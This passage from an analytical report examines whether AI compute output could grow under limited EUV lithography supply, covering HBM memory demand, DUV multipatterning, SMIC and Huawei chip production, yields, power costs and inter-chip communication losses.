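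The industry is moving toward using more EUV exposures for each processor's memory. TechInsights' *SK hynix D1c DRAM Node Analysis* expects the company's EUV-heavy 1c process to be the basis for HBM4E and HBM5. Chiam and colleagues say that Rubin has 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell, and that Rubin Ultra will have about four times as much as Rubin. Patel expects 3D DRAM to help later, because stacking memory cells vertically would greatly increase the number of bits from each exposure. Memory makers plan to introduce it by the end of the decade or early in the next.

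Replacing HBM with ordinary DRAM could cut the exposures needed for a given number of gigabytes by up to three-quarters, but AI processors would get too little bandwidth. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit, and Chiam and colleagues expect that to approach four times with HBM4. Patel argues that processors need bandwidth more than capacity, and only so many memory connections fit along a chip's edge. One HBM4 stack supplies about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary DRAM connected along the same length of edge would supply 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, or 20 to 40 times less. Most of the processor's arithmetic units would then sit idle, wasting exposures used to make the logic.

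### Scanners per gigawatt

Patel's figure of 3.5 scanners per gigawatt depends on how many exposures each scanner makes per year. Live in the Future's *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year* assumes 1.4 million, which would reduce the figure to 1.4 scanners per gigawatt.

In *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, Chen (2026) argues that scanners run at a much lower speed in memory factories. SK hynix disclosed in a filing an EUV order worth about $8 billion, or roughly 40 scanners. Chen assumes that half of them will support 100,000 new 1c wafers a month at five EUV layers each. That implies 25,000 exposures per scanner per month, or 43 wafers an hour at 80% uptime. He reasons that SK hynix would have ordered fewer scanners if they were much faster.

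The reasoning is fragile, because SK hynix may have bought scanners for later expansion or for processes with more EUV layers. But if Chen is right about memory and Patel's 75 wafers an hour holds for logic, a gigawatt needs about 4.7 scanners, 2.7 of them for memory. Removing EUV from all logic would then multiply output per scanner by only about 1.7.

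## Replacing EUV layers with DUV multipatterning

A chipmaker can print the finest lines of a 5nm-class chip without EUV. Replacing each EUV exposure takes roughly two to five DUV exposures, plus extra deposition and etching, and each added step can ruin some dies. TSMC used this method for high-volume production at 7nm. SMIC has taken it slightly beyond 7nm, with poor yields. A chipmaker with some EUV capacity could probably do better than SMIC by using it for the layers that DUV prints worst.

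### How far one exposure goes

The Rayleigh criterion, the optical formula for the smallest half-pitch, limits a single immersion exposure to a pitch of about 71 nanometres. Factories stay a little above this limit. For *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) tore down a Huawei phone chip that SMIC made without EUV. They found several wiring layers at a pitch of 80 to 82 nanometres, and say that leading-edge processes place such layers at the limit of single DUV exposures.

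SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* puts the tightest wiring pitch at 40 nanometres on N7 and 28 nanometres on N5. N7 therefore needs lines twice as dense as one DUV exposure can comfortably print, and N5 needs them nearly three times as dense.

### Ways to multiply the lines

The simplest method is to split a dense pattern between two masks. The factory prints every other line and etches it, then coats the wafer again, prints the missing lines in the gaps and etches those. Engineers call this litho-etch-litho-etch and can extend it to three or four masks. Each mask can hold almost any shape, so the method suits irregular patterns. Its weakness is alignment. If the second exposure lands 3 nanometres too far left, the gap to the left of each new line shrinks by 3 nanometres and the gap to its right grows by the same amount. One variant reduces this problem by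 coating the sides of the first lines with a thin film, which keeps the second set at a fixed distance.

Self-aligned double patterning needs only one exposure for the lines. The factory prints temporary lines, called mandrels, at twice the final pitch and deposits a thin film over everything. It then etches straight down, which clears the film from flat surfaces but leaves it on both sides of each mandrel. Removing the mandrels leaves two strips of film, called spacers, for each mandrel. The film's thickness sets the distance between them, so there is no second mask to misalign.

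In self-aligned quadruple patterning, the factory uses those spacers as a new set of mandrels and repeats the process, producing four lines for each one it printed. To reach a pitch of 28 nanometres, the scanner only has to print lines 112 nanometres apart. SemiAnalysis calculates that this needs a k₁ of 0.39, well above the physical limit of 0.25. It treats quadruple patterning as the most that chipmakers can economically do with a DUV scanner. By the same calculation, even an older "dry" DUV scanner, without the film of water, could produce N7's 40-nanometre pitch.

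Spacers form unbroken parallel lines, so the factory has to divide them into separate wires with cut masks. Cuts that are too close together for one DUV exposure have to go on separate masks. A layer whose lines need only one exposure can therefore need four or five exposures in total.

### One wiring layer at a 28-nanometre pitch

With EUV, a chipmaker can in principle print the lines of N5's lowest wiring layer, M0, and the gaps between their ends in one exposure, though it may need a second exposure for the gaps.

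TSMC showed a DUV version of the layer in its 2019 paper on N5 and said it took five DUV masks. An anonymous analyst on SemiWiki's forum infers that one mask made the lines, by quadruple patterning, and four made the cuts. The analyst also counts four lines in TSMC's image where the real N5 has five, which would put the DUV version at a pitch of 35 nanometres. The cuts would be harder at the real N5's pitch of 28 nanometres. But a patent from the Chinese equipment maker SiCarrier describes a 28-nanometre layer made with three exposures. The analyst thinks four is more realistic unless customers accept tighter restrictions on their designs.

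The table is a simplified count of the steps for four or five DUV exposures. It leaves out coating, developing, cleaning and inspection.

| Step | EUV | DUV, quadruple patterning |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures for lines | 1 | 1 |
| Exposures for cuts | 0–1 | 3–4 |
| Spacer depositions | 0 | 2 |
| Etches and removals | 2–3 | 10–11 |
| Total | 3–5 | 16–18 |

With DUV, the factory etches the mandrels once. It then etches back the film and removes the mandrels in each of two rounds, transferring the pattern between them. Finally, it etches once for each cut mask and once more to transfer the finished pattern into the insulator.

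The difference of about a dozen steps is consistent with what ASML tells investors about memory. According to Silicon Matter, ASML says EUV can remove over 100 of the 700 to 750 steps in making HBM. Across about five EUV layers, that is about 20 steps per layer, including minor steps that the table omits.

### Which layers could move back

Long parallel lines with few breaks, such as the fins that form the transistors, are the easiest to print with DUV. On SMIC's newest process, N+3, Ahmad and Wagner found fins about 32 nanometres apart, consistent with quadrupling a single pattern at 128 nanometres. Wiring layers with widely spaced breaks are also manageable. The SemiWiki analyst estimates that SMIC makes N+3's M2 and M3 with three exposures each, two for the lines and one for the cuts. M1 has small breaks packed closely together, so it takes four, and M0 takes four or five. The four lowest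 wiring layers would then need 14 or 15 exposures in total.

Vias are harder to multipattern than lines because each is a small hole, narrow in both directions, while spacers naturally produce long lines. The factory usually has to divide the holes among several masks. The analyst says vias are also harder than lines to print and etch, and can need about as many masks even when they are further apart. Contacts pose much the same problem.

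Dense cuts are difficult because DUV light blurs small shapes. A short rectangle on the mask prints as an ellipse or even a circle, and a rounded cut can leave pointed remnants at the end of a wire. The analyst sees these flaws in TSMC's image of its DUV layer.

Spacer patterning doesn't suit layers with lines in two directions. At 14nm, the lowest wiring layer had lines in both directions, and chipmakers printed it by litho-etch-litho-etch. Since 7nm, each of the lowest wiring layers has generally run in a single direction, which removes one obstacle to going back to DUV.

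A chipmaker would therefore move the looser wiring layers to DUV first and leave the vias, contacts and densest cuts on EUV. TSMC does not publish a list of its EUV layers, so it is hard to say how many of N5's 14 EUV layers would be easy to move.

### How errors add up

DUV multipatterning is difficult because more exposures have to line up, not because DUV scanners are less accurate than EUV scanners. SemiAnalysis gives an alignment accuracy of 1.5 nanometres for ASML's NXT:2100i immersion scanner, equal to that of the main EUV model ASML shipped in 2021.

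At a 28-nanometre pitch, with lines 14 nanometres wide and 14 apart, the opening for a cut must span the whole width of one line without touching the next. The best width is 28 nanometres, which leaves a margin of 7 nanometres on each side. That margin must cover misalignment, variation in the size of the opening and any error in the line's position. At N7's 40-nanometre pitch, the margin is 10 nanometres.

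Chipmakers can widen the margin for error in placing a cut by making neighbouring lines from materials that different chemicals etch. A cut can then overlap the next line without damaging it. The nearest line at risk is 56 nanometres away instead of 28, which increases the margin from 7 nanometres to 21. In the SemiWiki analyst's example, this technique reduces the number of cut masks from four to two but requires a more complicated sequence of films and etches.

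Quadruple patterning also introduces its own errors. If the mandrels are slightly too wide or a film is slightly too thick, the gaps between lines alternate between wide and narrow, a fault known as pitch walk. On N+3's M0 layer, Ahmad and Wagner measured line widths alternating between about 21.5 and 24 nanometres. Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* notes that edge placement errors become more severe as chipmakers push multipatterning further.

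Small losses compound with each added exposure. If replacing EUV with DUV adds 25 exposures and each ruins 1% of the remaining dies, 78% survive. If each ruins 2%, only 60% survive. These loss rates are invented, but a similar difference could make the same substitution tolerable in an experienced factory and ruinous in a less experienced one.

### Scanners, cost and time

Silicon Matter estimates that the 14 to 15 EUV layers on N5 replaced 30 to 40 DUV exposures, and that the 20 to 25 on N3 replaced 50 to 60. Those estimates, like its figures for N7+, work out to between two and three DUV exposures per EUV layer. M0 needs four or five, but the average is below the usual claim of three or four, probably because many EUV layers are loose enough to print with two DUV exposures.

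Replacing EUV takes fewer scanners than these numbers might suggest, because immersion scanners are fast. A factory that makes 100,000 N5 wafers a month needs about 13 EUV scanners, assuming 160 wafers an hour and 90% uptime. Replacing them with 30 to 40 DUV exposures per wafer would take 15 to 21 additional immersion scanners, each running at 295 wafers an hour. Even at four exposures per layer, it would take fewer than 30. ASML could make 21 in about two months at its 2026 capacity, although other customers want those machines too. Similarly, Fedasiuk and Torres think SMIC uses 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

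Cost estimates that seem to conflict can both be right because they measure different things. SemiWiki compares the cost of patterning a layer. It argues that two rounds of DUV litho-etch are much cheaper than one EUV exposure and use half the energy, and that four rounds are cheaper than two EUV exposures and use just under 85% of the energy of one. Fedasiuk and Torres cite an estimate that SMIC's 5nm process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's, but SMIC's costs also reflect a less mature factory, and its hardest layers need more than two DUV exposures. Because lithography is only part of the cost of a wafer, doubling lithography costs on a 14nm-class process would raise the wafer's cost by only about 19%, according to SemiAnalysis.

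Production takes longer as well. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC and its partners need around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Multipatterning cannot account for all of that time, since the figure includes packaging. A long cycle also slows improvement, because engineers wait longer to find out whether a change has raised the yield.

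### TSMC and Intel before EUV

TSMC's original N7 process is the best evidence that DUV can make AI chips at scale. N7 produced the A100, whose die covers more than 800 square millimetres, so DUV can make large dies. According to the SemiWiki analyst, TSMC developed and ran N7 on ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i scanners, which are older than today's immersion models. However, N7's wiring pitch is 40 nanometres, which double patterning can achieve.

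Intel's more ambitious 10nm process, comparable in density to N7, used quadruple patterning for wiring with a pitch as tight as 36 nanometres. Intel planned volume production for about 2016 but did not reach it until 2019. The analyst mentions a rumour that trouble controlling quadruple patterning caused the low yields of Intel 7, a later version of the process. Intel introduced several other new techniques at the same time, so multipatterning may not be the only cause of these problems. The company did eventually ship these chips in large numbers. Its experience suggests that going beyond double patterning can delay a capable manufacturer by years but does not make production impossible.

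### SMIC's 7nm family

SMIC has since taken DUV a little further than either company. It was shipping N+1, a 7nm-class process, by 2022, and followed it with N+2 in 2023 and then N+3, which Huawei uses for its Kirin 9030 phone chip. N+3's tightest wiring pitch is 32.5 nanometres. Ahmad and Wagner put N+3's logic density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 108 million they measured for TSMC's N6, which uses some EUV.

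TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* says SMIC's newest process, N+3, is significantly less scaled than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, although some reports describe it as 5nm-class. Ahmad and Wagner project that a successor, N+4, could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as N5. To get there, SMIC would have to shrink M2's pitch to about 35 nanometres, which would require quadruple patterning on that layer too, and probably do the same for M1. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible but expect the combination to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3. Epoch AI thinks Huawei will first use N+4 for an AI processor in late 2028.

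SMIC is becoming less dependent on new ASML scanners. CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026) cites a report that Chinese chipmakers are upgrading old ASML scanners to make 7nm chips. TrendForce relays a report that SMIC is testing a Chinese-built immersion scanner for the same purpose. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reports that China's scanner programme had moved beyond prototypes by July 2026. Ahmad and Wagner say that SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, at the government's direction.

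#### Yield

Tom's Hardware reports that only about one in five of the AI chips SMIC makes for the Chinese designer Cambricon meets its targets. Some of the rest might still work as slower or cheaper products. Fedasiuk and Torres also give 20% as the low end for SMIC's "5nm" process, though the teardown findings make it unclear which process they mean.

Yield falls sharply as dies get larger. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of Kirin phone chips, at 137 square millimetres, are good, but the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies without a flaw. Huawei seems to have responded by making its dies smaller. Its 2025 processor, the Ascend 910C, joined two dies of about 665 square millimetres, while the Ascend 950 joins two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, that change would raise the yield per die from about 18% to 35%.

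#### AI-chip output in 2026

Estimates of Huawei's output differ by almost a factor of two, partly because some count dies and others count processors.

| Source | What it estimates | 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Press report of Huawei's plans | Ascend dies | 1.6 million, enough for 0.8 million processors |
| Epoch AI | Ascend processors | 1.5 million, or 3 million dies |
| Tom's Hardware | Ascend 950PR processors only | Target of about 750,000 |

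The press report, Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, describes a plan from the year before. IEEE ComSoc adds that Huawei's projections included dies already in stock and the company's own guesses about yield, so they do not measure what SMIC can make. Epoch AI's total is more recent and matches what the *Wall Street Journal* reported. Epoch AI took its 950PR number from Tom's Hardware, so those two estimates are not independent. The total also includes 430,000 older 910C chips, many of whose logic dies reportedly came from TSMC before sanctions stopped the supply.

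Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million processors into the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the computing power it expects Nvidia to ship in 2026.

SMIC's capacity is just as uncertain. SemiAnalysis estimates 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of 2025, and 60,000 in 2026. Tom's Hardware describes a plan to increase 7nm and 5nm production fivefold to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of only about 20,000.

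Either figure is more than Huawei's AI chips need. Epoch AI's estimate includes 1.07 million processors from the Ascend 950 line, not counting the 910C. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. Even if only 20% are good, SMIC could make those processors from about 6,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis thinks 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. Phone chips and rival designers such as Cambricon compete for the same wafers, but memory supply explains China's small output of AI chips better than DUV does.

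### Is DUV enough?

SemiAnalysis argued in 2023 that a country like China could afford to make 5nm-class chips with DUV, and that SMIC's existing scanners could support well over 100,000 7nm wafers a month. Its more recent estimate of 60,000 a month for 2026 suggests that scanners were not the main limit on SMIC's production.

The sceptics mostly cite low yield. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) says that N+3 works for phone chips but will not be viable for data-centre AI chips, because too few of the large dies would work. Huawei is already using N+3 for the Ascend 950PR, so such chips can be made, but TechInsights may be right if it means they would be unprofitable. *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports experts' view that costs, yields and die sizes make further advances with DUV unlikely to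 be profitable.

Fedasiuk and Torres say DUV multipatterning would not make economic sense for TSMC or Samsung, which is true while both can buy EUV scanners. If scanners are in short supply, however, the alternative to DUV is making no additional chips. Suppose that only a third of the 60 large dies on a wafer are good, enough for 10 two-die processors. At about $40,000 each, Epoch AI's rough price for Nvidia's B300, they would sell for $400,000. Spending an extra $10,000 to process the wafer would hardly affect the decision to make them. Low yield matters more, because each bad die uses factory capacity that could have made a good one.

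DUV is therefore sufficient for AI chips at 7nm, as TSMC showed years ago, but it remains unproven at N5's density. No teardown has yet found a chip that dense made without EUV, and the layers SMIC would have to change next are among the hardest.

### Mixing EUV and DUV

SMIC has to print every layer with DUV, even the layers poorly suited to it. A chipmaker with a limited number of EUV exposures could instead move a few of the N5 EUV layers that are easiest to print with DUV and keep the rest on EUV. TSMC has already combined the two methods in N7+, which used EUV for no more than four layers.

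If a wafer normally needs E exposures and the chipmaker moves m of them to DUV, a fixed budget pays for E ÷ (E − m) times as many wafers. Total output rises as long as

yield after the change ÷ yield before > (E − m) ÷ E

The table applies this to N5, with 14 single-exposure EUV layers, and assumes three DUV exposures for each layer moved.

| EUV layers moved | EUV exposures left | DUV exposures added | Wafers from 1 million EUV exposures | Share of the original yield needed to break even |
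|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0 | 71,000 | 100% |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 83,000 | 86% |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 100,000 | 71% |
| 7 | 7 | 21 | 143,000 | 50% |
| 10 | 4 | 30 | 250,000 | 29% |

Moving four layers from EUV to DUV multipatterning lets a chipmaker produce 40% more wafers with the same number of EUV exposures. If the added steps reduce the number of good dies per wafer by a tenth, the chipmaker still gets 26% more compute from those exposures.

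The gain from each additional layer moved to DUV also grows. With 14 EUV exposures per wafer, removing one is worthwhile if it reduces the number of good dies per wafer by less than 7%. With five left, the reduction can be up to 20%. If exposures were the only limit, a chipmaker would have reason to keep moving layers until it reached the vias and dense cuts, where losses might rise faster than the gain. Limited factory space would probably stop it sooner, because moving ten layers would require 3.5 times as many wafers to use the same number of EUV exposures, and each wafer would also spend longer in the factory.

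For a whole data centre, the savings are smaller because memory uses EUV too. A gigawatt of Rubin processors needs about 2 million EUV exposures, 1.1 million of them for N3 logic. If TSMC moved five of N3's 20 exposures to DUV without losing yield, the total would fall by 14%. If the change also reduced the number of good dies per wafer by a tenth, TSMC would have to make about 6,000 more wafers, and the saving would shrink to 9%.

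## Power and communication costs of using more chips from older nodes

The calculations so far treat a FLOP/s on an older chip as equal to one on a newer chip. But a data centre built on an older node needs more silicon for the same FLOP/s, so it draws more electricity and passes more data between chips. The extra power is affordable, adding roughly 2% to 8% to the yearly cost of a data centre on the 5nm class and 4% to 17% on 7nm. Communication is the larger risk, and how much output it loses depends on the workload. Cheap bulk serving loses little, as probably does training, but serving each user at high speed can lose more than half of the output if the links between chips are slow.

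### The extra electricity

A chip designer can take the gain from a new TSMC node as higher speed, lower power or a mixture of the two. TSMC says N3E is 18% faster than N5 or uses 34% less power at the same speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Kicks Off 3nm Production*. Another TSMC comparison, which Shilov reproduces, puts the power saving at 32%. N2 uses 25% to 30% less power than N3E at the same speed, according to Focus Taiwan. TSMC's conference paper on N2 widened that range to between 24% and 35%, Tom's Hardware reported. The scaling figures in *Defying Moore* imply a saving of about 30% from 7nm to 5nm.

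Suppose a company wants to match one gigawatt of N3 compute with 5nm-class chips. If the N3 chips run 18% faster at the same power, the 5nm version needs about 1.2 gigawatts. If they run at the same speed on 34% less power, it needs 1 ÷ 0.66, or about 1.5 gigawatts. On 7nm, the range is 1.4 to 2.2 gigawatts. The earlier estimates of compute per wafer include N3's full gain in speed, so the low end of each range is consistent with them.

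Patel puts the cost of renting a gigawatt of AI compute at about $10 billion a year, and his interviewer says $10 billion to $13 billion. The table compares the cost of the extra power with that range. It assumes that electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour and that buildings, cooling and power equipment cost $12 billion per gigawatt, spread over 15 years without interest. Both figures are round numbers chosen for illustration.

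| | 5nm class | 7nm |
|---|---|---|
| Power for one gigawatt of N3 compute | 1.2–1.5 GW | 1.4–2.2 GW |
| Extra electricity per year | 1.6–4.5 TWh | 3.1–10.2 TWh |
| Cost of the extra electricity per year | $0.13–0.36 billion | $0.25–0.81 billion |
| Extra electricity as a share of yearly cost | 1–4% | 2–8% |
| Extra electricity and buildings as a share of yearly cost | 2–8% | 4–17% |

The table leaves out the extra processors and assumes that all of the power goes to circuits that improve with the node. The estimates are somewhat too high because some of the power goes to memory, which would use no more power on an older node. Accounting for the additional links between chips would raise the estimates again.

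Finding the power may be harder than paying for it. If 7nm chips replaced all 25 gigawatts of AI chips that Enverus forecasts for 2030, data centres would need 34 to 54 gigawatts to run them. But even a 17% cost increase is a weak reason for a buyer who cannot get enough N3 chips to refuse older ones.

### Why splitting a model loses performance

When a model runs across many chips, its data moves more slowly the farther it has to go. According to Patel, data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in the same rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. Each transfer between chips or racks also adds delay and uses power.

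DeepSeek R1, an open model that many hardware tests use, has 671 billion parameters, most of them in "experts", small sub-networks that specialise during training. Each expert layer has 256 experts, and each token uses eight of them. Operators spread the experts over many chips, so in every expert layer the chips have to send each token's data to its eight experts and then collect the results. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* counts roughly 120 of these exchanges in one pass through the model. If each pass produces one token, giving a user 100 tokens a second leaves 10 milliseconds per pass, or about 80 microseconds for each exchange and its associated arithmetic.

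A chip made on an older node has less compute than a newer chip of the same size, so the same job has to be spread over more chips, and more of the traffic goes over slower links. If the links are fast enough, a chip can work on the data that has already arrived while the rest is in transit, and the transfer adds almost no time. Otherwise, the chip sits idle until more data arrives, though a count of FLOP/s still includes its arithmetic units.

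### Testing the twentyfold gap

Patel's twentyfold difference between Hopper and Blackwell applies to serving DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5, another large open model, at 100 tokens a second. His own firm publishes a benchmark that tests the claim for DeepSeek. The table gives throughput in tokens per second per chip, with 8-bit arithmetic. The H100 and H200 are Hopper chips. The GB200 NVL72 rack joins 72 Blackwell processors with fast links, whereas the Hopper servers join eight.

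| Hopper chip | Tokens per second for each user | Hopper throughput | GB200 throughput | GB200's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 54 | 554 | 6,310 | 11× |
| H100 | 77 | 224 | 5,707 | 26× |
| H100 | 100 | 149 | 4,728 | 32× |
| H200 | 65 | 1,065 | 6,057 | 5.7× |
| H200 | 99 | 746 | 4,759 | 6.4× |
| H200 | 133 | 588 | 2,941 | 5.0× |

At 100 tokens a second, the lead is 32 times over the H100 but only about 6 times over the H200, and Patel's figure falls between the two. SemiAnalysis also warns that some setups use separate chips for reading prompts and writing answers. The benchmark then divides by the chips in only one of these groups, so the results are not directly comparable with those from ordinary setups.

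The large difference between the two Hopper chips probably comes from memory. At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes and eight H200s hold 1,128, so the model fits in one H200 server but has to be split across two H100 servers, which are connected by the slow network. The cloud company CoreWeave needed 16 H100s to run the model, but only four chips of a later Blackwell version. It measured just over six times the throughput per chip on the newer system and attributed the gain to reduced communication.

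At 76 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis measured 2,423 tokens per second per chip for the B200 in ordinary eight-chip servers and 5,749 for the GB200. Interpolating between the H200 results gives about 960 at that speed. The sixfold gap between the H200 and the GB200 is therefore a factor of about 2.5 from the processor and its memory, multiplied by about 2.4 from the rack.

Kimi K2.5 can't be tested at 100 tokens per second on the H200, which reaches at most 91, according to SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*. At that speed, the H200 produced 384 tokens per second per chip. The GB200 produced 1,545 at a similar speed of 103, four times as much, though its 4-bit arithmetic units helped. At slower speeds and with the same number format, the B200's output was only 1.6 to 1.9 times the H200's.

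Hopper and Blackwell are both made on 5nm-class nodes, so almost all of these gaps come from memory, links, number formats and Blackwell's second die. The gaps are therefore poor evidence against older nodes. The same caution applies to Rubin, which produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 in CoreWeave's test of DeepSeek R1 at one chosen speed. TSMC's figures for the move to N3 account for a factor of only 1.5 or a little more of that gain.

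### What an older node could adopt

Rack-scale links are the easiest of these improvements to reuse. They consist of switches, cables and the signalling circuits at the edge of each chip, and those circuits gain little from a newer node. Nvidia has built such a rack from 5nm-class chips, and Huawei has built a larger one from 7nm chips.

Larger packages could keep more traffic on the faster links. Nvidia plans to put four dies in one package for Rubin Ultra. By the earlier estimates of compute per square millimetre, a 5nm-class version of the two-die Rubin would need three or four dies, so it would fit in such a package and a rack would need no more packages than before. A 7nm version would need six to nine dies, well over the four Nvidia plans.

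Patel points out that communication between dies in one package is slower than within a single die, though far faster than between packages. As packages grow, networking, memory bandwidth and cooling become harder. His example is Tesla's Dojo, which joined 25 chips in a wafer-sized package but had no room for HBM. It was excellent at running an older type of image-recognition network but poor at running language models.

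More memory per chip would also help by reducing the number of chips that have to synchronize. The B200's 180 gigabytes let SemiAnalysis run Kimi K2.5 on four chips instead of the eight that the H200 needs. An older processor could use the same memory, if enough of it were available.

### Huawei's large Ascend systems

Huawei has had to make up for older nodes by using more chips. Its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, told Yicai Global in *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (2026) that China can overcome its chipmaking limits only with "super nodes" and clusters. A supernode is a group of processors linked fast enough to work as one machine. The first large one, CloudMatrix 384, joins 384 Ascend 910C processors across 16 racks. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that most of its processor dies came from TSMC's 7nm process, so it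 is a fair test of the node rather than of SMIC's manufacturing.

The figures below come from the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, except for the bandwidth per chip, which is calculated from the article's totals.

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 72 | 384 |
| Dense 16-bit petaFLOP/s | 180 | 300 |
| HBM capacity | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB |
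| HBM bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s |
| Link bandwidth per processor, each way | 900 GB/s | 350 GB/s |
| Power | 145 kW | 559 kW |
| Watts per 16-bit teraFLOP/s | 0.81 | 1.87 |

Huawei's system delivers more total compute than Nvidia's rack by using over five times as many processors, each about a third as fast. It also has slightly more link bandwidth per unit of compute. However, it uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation, or 2.5 times by Patel and colleagues' figures. The step from 5nm back to 7nm explains a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4. The rest must come from the chip's design and the links.

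Links at this scale use a lot of power because they have to be optical. Electrical signals deteriorate beyond about a metre, according to the trade journalist Tao Ran (陶然) in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (2026), and CloudMatrix needs 6,912 optical transceivers to span its racks. Huawei says that moving the optics closer to the processors in its next system, which has 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, replaces 40,000 conventional modules and saves more than 550 kilowatts (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). That saving is about 134 watts per processor, compared with CloudMatrix's total draw of about 1,450 watts per processor.

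Huawei's current system, the Atlas 950, still seems to use more power per operation than the GB200. Huawei lists 31.1 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits and about 100 kilowatts for a cabinet of 64 chips. If the cabinet draws that much, it uses about four times as much power per operation as the GB200, but the 100 kilowatts may be the limit of its power supply. Tom's Hardware described a version with 8,192 chips, but Huawei's product page lists a maximum of 1,024.

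#### How much of the compute is useful

Engineers from Huawei and a partner company tested CloudMatrix with DeepSeek R1. Their paper, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that moving data between servers instead of within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of latency. When generating answers at 20 tokens per second for each user, the system produced 1,943 tokens per second per processor. That is 1.29 tokens per second for each teraFLOP/s of 8-bit compute, compared with 1.10 for a published H100 result and 1.17 for the best published result on the H800, the H100's export version.

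At that speed, Huawei's throughput per FLOP/s was no lower than Hopper's, even though Huawei spread the model over 160 weaker processors. The comparison is Huawei's own, and the Nvidia results are from early 2025. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports a higher throughput of 2,400 tokens per second per processor, but exchanges between experts still took about 36% of the time.

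When Zuo and colleagues raised the speed for each user from 20 to 67 tokens a second, throughput fell by 72%, because each processor could handle only 8 requests at once instead of 96. In SemiAnalysis' test of the GB200, throughput fell by about a third when the speed rose from 25 to 75 tokens a second. The two tests used different prompt lengths and number formats, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that weaker chips lose more throughput at higher speeds.

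Customers have accepted these compromises. More than 1,000 of the 384-processor systems were in use by September 2026, according to TechNode.

### Which work suits older chips

In training, no user is waiting for the next token, and the chips can process large batches, which leaves time to overlap transfers with computation. Zuo and colleagues say that giving each group of chips its own share of the data, or its own block of layers, needs only modest traffic between servers. Splitting individual layers or experts across chips needs far more, so developers would have to keep it within a supernode. If they can do that, the losses from communication should be small.

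Reliability may be a bigger problem. Tao notes that Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 on 16,000 processors stopped 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. With three times as many processors and the same failure rate for each, a run would stop more than 20 times a day.

For serving, SemiAnalysis' comparison of the GB200 with the B200 isolates the effect of the links, because both use the same generation of processor. Each GB200 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with 71 others, while a B200 can do so with only seven others and is limited to 50 gigabytes a second beyond them. The table shows how much performance is lost to the slower links at different speeds, this time with 4-bit arithmetic. The last column applies the same loss to 7nm processors made without EUV, which without that loss would deliver 2.2 times as much compute per EUV exposure as N3 once memory is included.

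| Tokens per second for each user | GB200's lead over B200 | Output left with slower links | DUV-only 7nm relative to N3, per EUV exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.15× | 87% | 1.9 |
| 75 | 1.35× | 74% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.23× | 45% | 1.0 |
| 125 | 4.39× | 23% | 0.5 |
| 150 | 3.30× | 30% | 0.7 |
| 200 | 1.30× | 77% | 1.7 |

Bulk serving (first row) loses about an eighth of its output. Losses are largest at 100 to 150 tokens a second, where the model has to be spread over many chips and there is little time to overlap data transfers with computation. At 200 tokens a second, both systems generate answers on groups of only eight chips, so the larger rack has little advantage.

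These losses would be a pessimistic estimate for a well-designed 7nm system, which could have its own rack-scale links. They still matter to the exposure budget because an idle processor ties up the EUV exposures used to make its HBM. DUV-only 7nm chips provide more useful compute per EUV exposure than N3 chips only while at least 45% of their compute remains useful. An operator with both could use the 7nm chips for training and bulk serving, where they easily exceed that threshold, and keep the N3 chips for users who pay for speed.

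## How quickly production could move to older nodes

TSMC could deliver more of an existing 5nm-class processor in about three months if its production lines had room. A new processor for an old node would take about two years, and a new factory three to five. In 2026 the lines had no room. TSMC ran short of N3 wafers and converted N5 equipment to N3, which moved capacity away from the older node. This shortage is the closest thing to a test of how chipmakers would respond to an EUV limit, but it is weak evidence because factory space seems to have run out before scanners did.

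### The N3 shortage of 2026

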